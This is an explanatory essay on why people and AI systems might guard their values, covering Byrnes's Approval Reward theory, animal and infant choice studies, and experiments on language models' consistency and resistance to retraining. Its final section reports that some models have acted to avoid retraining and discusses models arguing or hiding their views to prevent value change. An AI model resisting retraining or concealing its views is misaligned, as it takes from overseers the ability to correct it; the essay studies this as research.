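Most artificial learners get rewards for what they do, regardless of what they think. Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following rules, which would give it no reason to follow them unobserved. But a person with Approval Reward can feel proud of following a rule in private, because the thought of being admired triggers the reward.

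People can also imagine how others would react to their desires. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire hikers and find reading embarrassing, Byrnes expects her to see the walks as what she really wants and the reading as a bad habit. If her friends admire scholars, he expects the reverse. He thinks this also determines which desires she would strengthen or remove if she could, for example with drugs or therapy.

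### Two reasons to keep a desire

A desire can be worth keeping because it is useful. For example, a researcher is more likely to find a cure for cancer if she keeps wanting one. This is the usual argument for goal preservation, and Byrnes thinks a planning agent without Approval Reward would have preferences about its desires only for this reason.

A desire can also be worth keeping because it wins approval. The researcher then benefits from wanting a cure whether or not she finds one. Her friends can't read her mind, but her own reward system responds to her thoughts and can reward her for a desire they would admire. If her friends started to admire climate research instead, she would lose this reason to keep wanting a cure.

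Let K be how much she would lose, by her present values, if she stopped wanting a cure. Let A be how good it feels to see herself as someone who wants one, and B how good it would feel to see herself as someone who had moved on to climate research. If she simply adds these up, she will prefer to keep the desire when

K + A > B

Suppose K is 3. While her friends admire cancer research, A is 4 and B is 1, so she prefers to keep the desire. If their admiration shifts until A is 1 and B is 5, she would rather change, because K + A is now 4, which is less than B. For an agent without Approval Reward, A and B are both zero, so it prefers to keep the desire whenever K is above zero.

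In this example, approval strengthens guarding at first and weakens it later. Byrnes claims only that Approval Reward creates no general pressure to keep one's desires. How much it loosens a person's hold on their desires depends on what their friends admire.

| Desire | Does having it help to satisfy it? | Would friends approve of keeping it? | Likely attitude to losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's wish to look after their children | Yes | Yes | Strong resistance |
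| A smoker's craving for cigarettes | Yes | Usually not | Relief |
| A teenage ambition that friends have outgrown | Yes | No | Little resistance |
| A secret love of chess | Yes, if playing matters for its own sake | They have no opinion | Depends on how much playing matters |

We therefore can't use the parent's refusal of the pill to judge whether Byrnes is right, because both reasons favour refusing. The smoker is a more informative case. An agent that cared only about getting cigarettes would want to keep its craving, but many smokers would gladly lose theirs. However, smokers also care about their health, which gives them a reason to quit even if nobody else has an opinion about their smoking.

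Byrnes thinks approval usually matters more than usefulness because people seldom carry out long plans without approval. He believes that an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class now because she wants to be a doctor in 15 years is almost always motivated by the pride she feels today. Someone saving for a car likewise enjoys telling friends about the plan, or imagining telling them. But he accepts that other drives can produce plans. A hungry person may go to a shop for food even if they find the trip embarrassing.

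### Exceptions that Byrnes accepts

Byrnes notes that people approve of growth and object to brainwashing. Their standards for telling the two apart can also change, and they generally accept new standards that seem good by the old ones.

Approval can also make some desires harder to change, because it influences whom a person admires. A young man who admires soldiers may come to value discipline and then choose disciplined people as heroes. Their imagined approval would then make him value discipline even more. Byrnes expects this effect to be mild.

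One reader's experience suggests that the effect could be stronger, though this is only one anonymous account. The reader reported that after replacing the person whose approval they usually imagined with a fictional character they chose, they began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before. If people can choose an imaginary audience that approves of what they already want, Approval Reward could help them keep their present values.

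People also make ordinary plans to impress others. A musician who wants an audience to admire her next year has a reason to preserve that desire, because she might stop practising without it. Byrnes accepts that this kind of desire leads to goal preservation, which is one of his reasons for doubting that an AI system with Approval Reward would be safe.

Byrnes also accepts that people are imperfect at hiding their intentions, so others can reward or punish them for what they really want. The commitment theory starts from this point. He thinks this plays a small part in human approval-seeking, but it could give people a reason to keep the values their partners rely on.

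### Do people admire a change of heart?

Byrnes illustrates how people view change with a joke: "I'm open-minded, you're persuadable, he's a flip-flopper". People may describe the same change as a virtue in themselves and a fault in someone else. If other people usually see the change as a fault, Approval Reward should make a person more reluctant to change.

Social drives often lead people to guard their moral values. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt found that people thought leaders were hypocritical for abandoning a moral position. Someone who imagined that reaction would have a reason to keep their moral views. Byrnes's theory therefore explains why people let go of old tastes and ambitions better than why they would let go of moral commitments.

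The drug studies also fit poorly with Byrnes's view. People widely admire kindness and empathy, so Approval Reward should make a kindness pill attractive, but these were among the traits that participants were most reluctant to change with a drug. Byrnes could reply that participants imagined others disapproving of the pill itself, which fits the finding that most of them objected to the pill rather than to the improvement.

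### People with unpopular convictions

Some people stand by their convictions when almost everyone around them disapproves. One reader of Byrnes's essay cited Galileo and Ignaz Semmelweis, the 19th-century doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes argues that rebels are almost certainly following norms too, but get them from elsewhere. They may admire a historical figure or a film character, or belong to a culture that admires being unique. He points out that 13-year-olds ignore the norms of 40-year-olds but copy those of 17-year-olds.

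This is plausible for many teenagers, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone who defies their neighbours might be seeking the approval of someone they have never met. Another reader complained that if the concept can explain saving for a car, it can explain almost anything, and could not see how its predictions differed from those of rival theories.

A fairer test would identify the admired person in advance. Suppose a vegetarian learns that her favourite writer finds vegetarians tiresome. This tells her nothing new about how animals suffer, so her concern is as useful to them as before, but she can no longer imagine the writer admiring it. If Byrnes is right, she should become more willing to take a pill that would end her concern. If she refuses as firmly as ever, she is probably guarding it for the animals' sake.

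### People with psychopathic traits

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is weak or absent in roughly 1% of people, whom he calls sociopaths. He suggests that their bodies react weakly to social encounters, which dampens all the rewards from the circuit. If so, their preferences about their own desires should depend mainly on how useful those desires are, and those who plan well should guard their goals more firmly than other people do.

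The available evidence doesn't directly test whether social drives weaken guarding. PsyPost's *How specific psychopathic traits influence personal identity* reports a study in which people with psychopathic traits were less likely to identify with their social relationships. That fits a weak social drive, but people who care little about relationships don't necessarily resist changes to their other values.

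*Psychopathy: The Self* offers an informal typology based on impressions from conversations with a small circle of friends who have psychopathic traits. People of one type have hardly any stable identity and become whatever the situation requires. People of another type, organised around power, have a more rigid self-image and are largely immune to shame. The first type fits Byrnes's idea that imagined approval does much to build a person's self-image. The second is harder to explain, because their self-image seems to survive without much concern for approval. However, people with a rigid self-image do not necessarily guard their goals firmly.

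Byrnes did not predict these patterns. When a reader asked how sociopaths form preferences about their own desires, he answered that he didn't know. In May 2026 he added that sociopaths' accounts made sense in his model. Psychopathic people can be impulsive, so if they turned out to guard their goals weakly, poor foresight could explain it without refuting the theory.

### Is there evidence for the circuit?

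Nobody has found the cells that Byrnes's theory requires. He proposes that one group of neurons marks a person as a friend and another marks them as an enemy, with each group suppressing the other. He bases this on the hunger system, in which one group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry and a neighbouring group when it is full. He writes in the comments on *Social drives 2* that the friend and enemy neurons are "not yet known to science", and he suspects they are among hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied.

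The theory is also still changing. In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier post on social motives, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

Byrnes argues that the drive for approval is innate because children care about approval early, nearly everyone cares about it, and people can't stop caring even when they know it will make no difference. But babies depend on adults from birth, so they could also learn very early that approval predicts food and comfort. One reader suggested that asking what the community would approve of is a sensible rule when the future is hard to predict. Byrnes replied that intelligent agents drop such rules when they stop being useful, just as he doesn't always wear boots in the snow. His reply works if people follow the rule deliberately, but a learned emotional reaction may be harder to drop.

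Byrnes thinks selection favoured Approval Reward because people are poor planners. An ideal planner would seek approval only when it was useful, but a person who has to work out when it is useful will often forget or not bother. Someone who enjoys approval will gain allies anyway. If he is right, approval-seeking is an adaptation, and people's relaxed attitude to value change is a by-product.

### What follows for other learners

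In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes applies the same contrast to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that planning algorithms search for whatever actions best achieve their objective, and that people are less ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts. An ASI built on such algorithms would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers built it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

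One critic of the December essay objected that Byrnes treats an idealised agent as the norm and people as the exception, even though people are the only known example of human-level general intelligence. Byrnes answered that intelligence doesn't require compassion, since some people lack it and most can switch it off towards enemies. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that a person without social drives would guard their goals more firmly.

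A reply to the 2026 essay is more relevant to value change. The commenter observed that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often reinforces those values. A devout man who recovers from an illness may thank God and become more devout, without planning to protect his faith. If this is common, human values are more stable than Byrnes's argument suggests, although they persist passively.

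If Byrnes is right, other learners that plan would guard their goals more firmly than people do. The evolutionary theories of guarding imply that a machine would guard its goals less than people do, because it would lack the human adaptation. Byrnes's prediction is about agents that learn mainly by reinforcement and planning. He treats language models separately because they imitate people.

The prediction could be true even if Approval Reward does not exist. People may let their values drift because they don't see the change coming, or because they expect to be content afterwards. A machine that foresaw the change and judged it by its present goals would then resist more than people do. So the warning that people may be a misleading guide to how strongly machines would resist is better supported than Byrnes's explanation of why people resist less.

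## Do simpler learners also cling to past choices?

If a capuchin monkey turns against a sweet because it rejected that sweet earlier, the reason can't be a specifically human concern for reputation or group identity. Psychologists have looked for this kind of persistence in monkeys, babies, rodents, pigeons and people who can't remember what they chose. They have found some, but statistical faults make several of the best-known results weaker than they seem.

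### The free-choice experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice method in 1956, and the cross-cultural studies of dissonance also used it. Participants rate or rank items before and after choosing between two that they like about equally. Researchers add the chosen item's rise to the rejected item's fall and call the total the "spread". Dissonance theorists attribute the spread to the discomfort of giving up something with good points for something with faults. Unlike the essay experiments, this method doesn't ask anyone to argue against their own opinion.

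Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, adapted the method for children and monkeys. Thirty children aged four rated stickers by matching them to a row of smiley faces, until the experimenter had found sets of three that a child liked equally. The child chose between two stickers from a set, A and B, and then between the rejected one and the third, C. Six capuchins did the same with M&M's, and the researchers judged how much a monkey liked each colour by how quickly it came to fetch one. In a control condition, the experimenter decided whether the child or monkey got A or B.

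After making the first choice themselves, children took C 63% of the time and monkeys 60%. When the experimenter made that choice for them, children took C 47% of the time and monkeys 38%. Egan and her co-authors concluded that rejecting something makes it less attractive, and that this effect requires neither language nor much experience of making decisions.

### How stable preferences can look like changed ones

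Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that these results could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. A child who gives three stickers the same rating may still like one slightly more than another. If the child picks A over B, three of the six possible orders of preference remain likely: ABC, ACB and CAB. C comes before B in two of those three, so children who followed their slight preferences would choose C over B about two-thirds of the time, which is more often than Egan's children or monkeys did. The control condition doesn't solve the problem, because a child who is handed a sticker by the experimenter reveals nothing about their taste and would still be expected to take C half the time.

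This criticism does not fully apply to one detail of the monkey study. In the first control session, the experimenter gave each monkey the colour it had picked two months earlier, so the monkey faced the same rejected colour and the same C as before. If its preferences were stable, it should have chosen the same way both times. But the gap between the two conditions did not differ detectably between these sessions and later ones. With only six monkeys, this is only weak evidence.

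The version with ratings has the same fault. Suppose 100 people all rate a Monet print one point above a Van Gogh, but the ratings are slightly inaccurate. In truth, 75 of them like the Monet better by two points, and 25 like the Van Gogh better by two points. Everyone chooses the print they really prefer and then rates both prints accurately. For the 75 who chose the Monet, its lead has grown from one point to two, a spread of 1. For the 25 who chose the Van Gogh, it has gone from one point behind to two points ahead, a spread of 3. The average spread is

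0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5

although nobody's taste has changed. Chen and Risen's proof generalises this example. If the first ratings are right on average, the average gap between two items should stay the same. But people who choose the higher-rated item will tend to like it by more than that gap, and people who choose the other will tend to like it by less or not at all. Sorting people by their choices therefore produces a positive spread in both groups.

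To test this, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, and half chose after it. The spread was 2.20 places for those who chose before and 1.75 for those who chose after, whose rankings couldn't have been affected by the choice. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So choosing may have had some effect, but comparing the spread with zero would have greatly exaggerated it.

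Alós-Ferrer and Shi found in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is wrong as stated and holds only under further conditions. But the experiments don't depend on the proof, and they show that the fault occurs in practice.

### Designs that avoid the fault

Researchers have since used designs that avoid this fault, such as asking a comparison group for its choice only after the second rating. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no sign that publication bias had inflated it. An earlier review, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013), found an average of 0.26. The effect therefore seems real but modest in people.

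Another solution is to stop preferences from guiding the first choice. In *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) had 96 four-year-olds reach into a stocking and pick one of two toys without looking. The toys differed only in colour, so the children could not feel which was which. The researchers also tricked seven capuchins into thinking they had a choice. An experimenter appeared to hide two Skittles of different colours in a box of wood shavings but secretly removed one, so the monkey could find only the other.

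| Learners | Could taste guide the first choice? | Took the new item after choosing | Took the new item when given no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 four-year-olds (2007) | Yes | 63% | 47% |
| 6 capuchins (2007) | Yes | 60% | 38% |
| 96 four-year-olds (2010) | No | 67% | 35% |
| 7 capuchins (2010) | No | 60% | 49% |

The children's result is fairly strong, although part of the gap comes from the children who had no choice, since they tended to want the toy they had not been given. The monkeys' result is weaker. Egan and colleagues used one-sided tests, and by the usual two-sided test neither the 60% nor its difference from 49% is statistically significant.

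The effect may also depend on what people are choosing. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used lotteries with known prizes and odds. They steered people towards or away from target lotteries by pairing each one with a lottery that was obviously worse or obviously better. Participants then made eight choices, each between a target and a new lottery. In the main analysis of 586 people, those who had previously chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, almost the same as the 6.02 times for those who had previously rejected them.

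A dissonance theorist would have expected little effect in this experiment, since nobody regrets turning down an obviously worse lottery. But the result counts against the idea that merely choosing something makes people like it. Perhaps people rely on their past choices only when they are unsure what they like. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people learn their own preferences partly by watching what they do, the same way they learn other people's. It cites an experiment in which people tasted jams and picked a favourite. The experimenters secretly switched the jams, and participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

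### Infants and people with amnesia

Babies have had little time to learn that other people dislike inconsistency. In 2020 Alex Silver, Lisa Feigenson and colleagues reported seven experiments with 189 infants in *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*. Medical Xpress' *Babies' random choices become their preferences* (2020) describes the procedure. Babies aged 10 to 20 months crawled to one of two equally bright soft blocks. The researchers took that block away and offered the rejected block alongside a new one, and the babies reliably chose the new one. The preference disappeared when the researchers, rather than the babies, had picked the first block.

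That control has the same weakness as the sticker control, because handing a baby a block reveals nothing about the baby's preferences. Silver's team concluded from the whole series that neither existing preferences nor a liking for novelty explained the results. However, *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age* (Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues, 2022) reached a different conclusion about the youngest children. The researchers gave 200 children aged 16 to 36 months a blind choice between two toys. Children of 26 months and older later avoided the toy they had rejected and favoured the one they had chosen, but the data from younger children provided evidence against any such effect.

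The choices between blocks may have reflected slight preferences that a blind choice hides. Or a blind choice may be too abstract for a baby, who would have to think about a toy it rejected without seeing. Either way, the effect doesn't seem to depend on a well-developed sense of self. Grosse Wiesmann's team had expected it to appear along with children's self-concept, but their measures of self-concept in the second year of life did not predict it.

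Adults with amnesia offer a different test, because people who can't recall a choice can't be trying to justify it. *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues, 2001) reports that people with amnesia changed their preferences after a free choice as much as other participants did. People without amnesia who were distracted by another task also changed theirs as much. The researchers inferred that the change can be fairly automatic and doesn't require people to remember or think about the inconsistency.

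But Lieberman's team used the standard design nine years before Chen and Risen showed that it was flawed. People with amnesia still have tastes, and their choices reflect them, so the two groups could have shown the same spread even if nobody's preferences had changed. Chammat (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, also reached the opposite conclusion, that people do need to remember the choice for their preferences to change. The amnesia finding is therefore much less secure than its frequent citation suggests.

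### Sunk costs in rodents, monkeys and people

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has spent and can't recover. It should not affect what they do next, but people often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. One explanation, which doesn't apply to rats, is that people have publicly committed themselves and don't want to look foolish.

In 2018 Brian Sweis and colleagues compared mice, rats and people on similar tasks. The rodents ran around a loop with four feeding sites that offered different flavours. At each site, a tone signalled how long they would have to wait. They could skip the offer or accept it, and they could still leave after accepting but before the food came. In the human version, described in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, people had 30 minutes to collect four-second video clips from four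 categories, and a download bar showed the wait for each clip. In all three species, when the remaining wait was the same, individuals that had already waited longer were more likely to stay.

Time spent deciding whether to accept did not have this effect. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* found something similar when rats had no separate area for deciding. They seemed to treat the first few seconds of the wait as time to decide, and sunk costs affected them only after that.

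In 2022 Torben Ott and colleagues pointed out that an animal can seem to care about sunk costs when it doesn't. The free-choice experiment has a similar fault. Suppose a mouse is keen on the food during half of its visits and lukewarm during the other half. In every ten seconds of waiting, it has a 10% chance of leaving if it is keen and a 50% chance if it is lukewarm, however long it has already waited. If a visit has just begun and ten seconds remain, the chance that the mouse will stay is 70%. If the mouse has already waited 20 seconds and ten remain, the chance is 81%, even though the wait hasn't made the mouse any more willing to stay. Most of the lukewarm visits have ended by then, so a visit that is still going is more likely to be a keen one.

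Animals have shown similar persistence in other tasks. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* reports that mice often kept pressing for a reward after the number of presses required had become unreasonable. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, monkeys used a joystick to follow a moving target and could give up at any time. The longer they had followed it, the more likely they were to finish, even when starting again would have been less work. A visual signal that more work remained reduced the effect, so part of the persistence probably came from uncertainty about how much was left.

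Wikenheiser and Redish (2012), in *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task*, described the earlier findings in other species as mixed at best. But if even some of the newer results hold up against Ott's criticism, people don't need a reputation to defend to keep investing in something because of what they have already spent on it.

### Pigeons that prefer food they worked for

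People tend to like a group more after a severe initiation than after a mild one. Dissonance theorists say this is because people need to justify the ordeal. Similarly, according to the 2007 paper by Egan and colleagues, pigeons prefer a feeder they associate with more pecking, and starlings value rewards that take them more effort to get.

The simpler explanation is contrast. Suppose a pigeon's state is 0 after one peck and −4 after many, and food raises it to 10 in both cases. The food then improves the pigeon's state by 10 after one peck and by 14 after many. If the bird learns how much each feeder improves its state, it will prefer the one that followed more work, without needing to justify the effort. Pigeons also come to value signals that follow only a delay, which fits this account. The pigeon researchers suggested that contrast might explain the human findings as well.

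The effect is not well established. In 2007 Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues reported six failed attempts to replicate an influential version of it. Results in rats are also inconsistent. In one study, rats ran faster towards food after pulling a heavier weight, but they may just have been more aroused. When another researcher gave rats one food for a lot of work and another for a little, the rats showed no preference between the two.

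### How a reward learner becomes sticky

A learner can persist with past choices without feeling any discomfort. The update rule that describes how a mouse learns to expect cheese is enough, if good news about the chosen option counts for more than bad news:

V_new = V_old + 0.3 × δ if the outcome is better than expected

V_new = V_old + 0.1 × δ if the outcome is worse than expected

Suppose options A and B each have a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise give 0. The learner begins with a forecast of 0.5 for both and chooses A four times, winning twice and losing twice. The first win is 0.5 better than expected, so its forecast for A rises by 0.3 × 0.5, to 0.65. The loss that follows is 0.65 worse than expected, but the forecast falls by only 0.1 × 0.65, or 0.065. The table compares this learner with one that uses a rate of 0.2 for both wins and losses.

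| Result of choosing A | Forecast with unequal rates | Forecast with equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Loss | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Win | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Loss | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The learner with equal rates now values A slightly less than B and is ready to try B. The other learner still prefers A, although A has done no better than that learner expected at the start.

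The difference grows with time. If A pays off with probability p, the forecast of the learner with unequal rates settles on average around

0.3p / (0.3p + 0.1(1 − p))

When p is 0.5, the average forecast for A is 0.75. It takes four losses in a row to bring the forecast from 0.75 to below B's forecast of 0.5. The average stays above 0.5 unless A pays off less than a quarter of the time, so the learner could stay with A long after A had become the worse option. Which option it sticks to depends partly on luck, since an early loss on A would have sent it to B.

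### Do people learn this way?

In 2017 Germain Lefebvre, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues fitted models of this kind to people's choices between symbols that paid small amounts of money. The participants seemed to learn more from good news than from bad. In another study that year, Palminteri's team showed participants what the rejected symbol would have paid. For that symbol, bad news counted for more. So people gave more weight to news that confirmed their choice. If the sticky learner did this too, its forecast for B would drift down towards 0.25 while its forecast for A rose to 0.75, even though both options paid the same.

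Valérian Chambon and colleagues found in 2020 that participants showed this bias when they chose freely but not when they had to pick a particular option, which resembles the results with babies and four-year-olds. The researchers' simulations suggested that the bias can help a learner earn more. It could therefore be an adaptation, but one that would also benefit an animal with no reputation to maintain, such as a foraging rat.

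Other researchers doubt that the two learning rates differ. People may simply tend to repeat their last choice, regardless of the outcome. Leaving this habit out of a model can make the repetition look like unequal learning. In 2021 Michiyo Sugawara and Kentaro Katahira fitted a model that allowed for both. Habit explained the data from their online experiment better than unequal learning did. They also reanalysed two published data sets in which others had reported unequal learning, and confirmed it in only one. Palminteri replied in 2023 with a reanalysis of nine experiments and 363 participants. Allowing for habit made the difference between the learning rates smaller but did not remove it.

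This dispute matters for understanding how people learn, but it matters less for the question of where value-guarding comes from, because both a habit of repeating choices and a bias towards news that confirms those choices make a learner persist without any concern for how it looks to others.

### From sticky choices to guarded values

The results with children, monkeys and rodents vary in quality, but together they support passive persistence and make it unlikely that people need a specifically human social adaptation to stick with their past choices. Social life may still strengthen the effect in people. For example, a poster of faces led Japanese participants to justify their choices.

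Clinging to a past choice is different from actively guarding a preference against change. The sticky learner doesn't predict what it will prefer later. If an engineer lowered its forecast for A to 0.3, it would choose B on the next turn and would have done nothing to prevent the change. A monkey that passes over a yellow sweet isn't resisting a change to its preferences either. If the experiment worked as intended, its preferences had just changed quite easily. Most of these studies also concern toys, snacks and pictures, which matter much less to people than their children or religion.

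The animal evidence therefore doesn't favour either explanation of why a parent refuses the pill, because both predict only passive persistence in animals with little foresight. A better test would offer an animal a change it could foresee. Researchers could teach a monkey that a certain drink makes it indifferent to its favourite fruit for a day, then see whether it refuses the drink. A refusal would be hard to interpret, because the monkey might only have learned that the drink leads to duller meals. It would show that the monkey was guarding a preference only if the researchers had made the day after the drink as enjoyable as any other.

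## Do trained AI systems guard their values, and why?

AI systems can learn, but they have no ancestors who benefited from keeping promises or defending a group. So they seem to be the decisive test of whether guarding values requires human evolution.

The most capable AI systems are language models, and the human writing they learn from is full of people who keep vows, refuse bribes and resist brainwashing, as well as fictional robots that don't want to be switched off. A model could learn to guard its values by copying these texts even if the trait evolved in people, much as it can write convincingly about hunger without needing to eat.

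Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that humans guard their values because of an evolved adaptation and that guarding follows from learning in general. They think a language model would have a 70% chance of guarding its values if the adaptation explanation is right, because it would copy humans, and an 80% chance if the learning explanation is right. Finding that a language model guards its values should then raise their confidence in the learning explanation from 50% to only 53%. For a capable learner that had never seen human data, the 70% might drop to 10%, and the same finding would raise their confidence to 89%.

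### Four sources of guarding in a model

Some models have acted to avoid retraining. That alone reveals little about why people guard their values, because at least four things could make a model behave as if it were guarding its own.

| Source | What happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model does what a person or fictional robot in its training text would do | Guarding varies with the character the model plays, and weakens if developers remove such stories from the text |
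| Training for steadiness | Developers reward answers that stick to certain values under pressure | Guarding appears after that training and mainly covers the values the developer chose |
| Passive persistence | Later training only partly overwrites what earlier training put in place | The model is slow to change, but does nothing differently when it learns that a change is coming |
| Planning from its own values | The model foresees that a change would lead to outcomes it now considers worse | Guarding depends on what the change would do, and the model finds ways to prevent it that nobody taught it |

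Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by telling one copy of a model that its next round of training will reverse something it values, and another copy that the training will only improve its spelling. Passive persistence predicts that both copies will behave the same way until the training starts. If the first copy argues or hides its views and the second does not, the first must be responding to what it was told about the training.

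Imitation and planning are harder to tell apart, because a model that copies a person who plans ahead will also respond to the forecast. Both can also operate in the same model, which might pick up its values from human writing and then protect them because it has the foresight and self-knowledge that active guarding requires.

### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

The best-known experiment on consistency in a language model uses a method from dissonance research. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 150 essays, each in a separate conversation. Fifty praised Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, 50 criticised him and 50 were about the normal distribution, the bell curve used in statistics. The model could supposedly choose whether to praise or criticise Putin, but the researchers said that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

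They then asked GPT-4o, in what they described as an unrelated task, to rate Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. They told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". GPT-4o's ratings varied between accounts and from day to day, so the researchers ran the conversations in threes on the same account and day: one with a positive essay, one with a negative essay and one about the normal distribution. Compared with the conversations about the normal distribution, its ratings of Putin were about one standard deviation higher after a positive essay and one lower after a negative essay. Relative to the spread of ratings within each group, these shifts are larger than researchers usually find in people.

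A rival explanation is that a language model chooses each word based on the text already in the conversation, called its context window. If that text includes a page of praise for Putin, the model is likely to add more praise, even if it has no tendency towards consistency.

Lehr and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 900 conversations. They offered GPT-4o the same apparent choice as before in half of the conversations and told it what to write in the other half. The table shows GPT-4o's average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall average.

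| Essay | Told what to write | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Praising Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Criticising Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the normal-distribution essays, the shift was about a third larger in both directions when GPT-4o was given an apparent choice. To check whether it had simply written better essays when it could choose, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin. The effect of choice remained after they accounted for those ratings. They concluded that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self, though they did not claim that it is conscious.

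Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the context window is not a rival hypothesis, because everything a language model writes depends on it. Offering a choice changes the wording of the prompt, and small changes in wording can alter a model's output dramatically. They also repeated the first study three times, and in some conversations the user supplied the essay. The ratings shifted towards the essay whoever had written it. Dissonance can't explain the shift when the user supplied the essay, because someone who has only read an essay has no act of their own to justify.

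Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choice and no choice, so their results do not explain the extra third. In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr and colleagues (2025) reported new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. They also stressed that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance.

The effect of choice is also odd because GPT-4o showed it more clearly than people did. When 39 laboratories ran this kind of experiment on people, students who could refuse to write the essay changed their attitudes no more than those who could not. The model may have learned the effect from textbooks, since psychologists have written for decades that free choice increases attitude change. It would then be copying a theory about people that might be mistaken. Researchers could test this explanation by looking for the effect in a model trained only on text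 from before 1957, when Festinger proposed his theory.

Google's Gemma 2 behaved differently in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), where it played characters in simulated versions of three classic experiments, including the 1959 study in which students lied about a dull task. Characters without special instructions never changed their attitudes. Attitudes shifted only when the researchers made the model work through steps taken from a psychological theory, such as looking for a conflict between a character's attitudes and behaviour and choosing a way to resolve it. Even then, the researchers had to adjust the scenes by hand. In early versions, all the characters started in the same place, such as a café, which didn't suit some of them and caused dissonance the researchers had not intended.

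None of this is evidence that models guard their values. If GPT-4o's stated opinion of a famous politician counts as a value, the model guarded it badly. It changed that opinion after writing a single essay, even though it had been told to ignore the essay.

### Models with a political identity

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of political reasoning on ten models. The models' answers did not correlate strongly with people's in any of the four, although many comparisons are missing because some models gave too few usable answers. In one of the original studies, people moved closer to their party's position on an energy law when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation. A model that had learned identity-protective cognition from people might be expected to show similar partisan reasoning.

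These models were not playing a character, so they had no assigned political affiliation to bias their reasoning. Pate and colleagues cite other studies in which models showed something like motivated reasoning after researchers gave them a political affiliation or another personal trait. Imitation would explain why the bias appears only when a model is playing a character.

But giving a model a political character does not seem to make it resist changing its position. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) told five models to play an American from the left, the centre or the religious right and comment on news about policy disputes. The choice of character accounted for roughly 11% to 25% of the variation in the models' positions. The researchers then added a user's opinion, political identity or both. Whether the model was playing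 a character explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user shifted its position.

According to Kahan's theory, a committed conservative should resist a stranger's left-wing opinion more than someone with no political views would. The models adopted a committed conservative's opinions but not this added resistance. However, each test was a single exchange with nothing at stake, and other language models scored the answers.

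Without a character, models differed widely in how they responded to users' opinions. Llama-3.3-70B moved a long way towards whatever opinion the user expressed, while Qwen3-32B barely moved. Kimi K2.5 leaned left when the user's opinion was right-wing and right when it was left-wing. A model guarding its own view would stay where it was, so these shifts are not a sign that Kimi K2.5 was guarding one.

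### Preferences that survive further training

Passive persistence is easier to demonstrate. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained small open models on survey questions that divide Americans, varying the share of answers that matched each side. They then tested whether training on new mixtures of answers could remove a model's existing preference for Democrats or Republicans.

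The outcome depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers, could remove any preference with a roughly balanced mixture. Direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left the model's preference close to its starting point unless the new answers clearly favoured the other party. With some training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, no mixture could bring certain models back to neutral.

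GRPO compares the rewards for several answers that a model gives to the same question. Suppose the training rewards the Democratic answer, but the model gives the Republican one all eight times. None of the answers gets a reward, so there is no difference to learn from and the model doesn't change. This resembles the sticky learner that keeps choosing option A and never finds out whether B has become better.

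A model's history also affected how firm its preference was. Liu and colleagues told some Democratic-leaning models to ignore earlier instructions and pick the Republican answer. Models that had leaned Democratic since their first round of training switched on 14% of the questions they had previously answered the Democratic way, compared with 39% for models that had been neutral after that round. In another test, the researchers partly undid the last round of training, which flipped 59% of Democratic answers in models that had started out Republican but only 1% in models that had always leaned Democratic.

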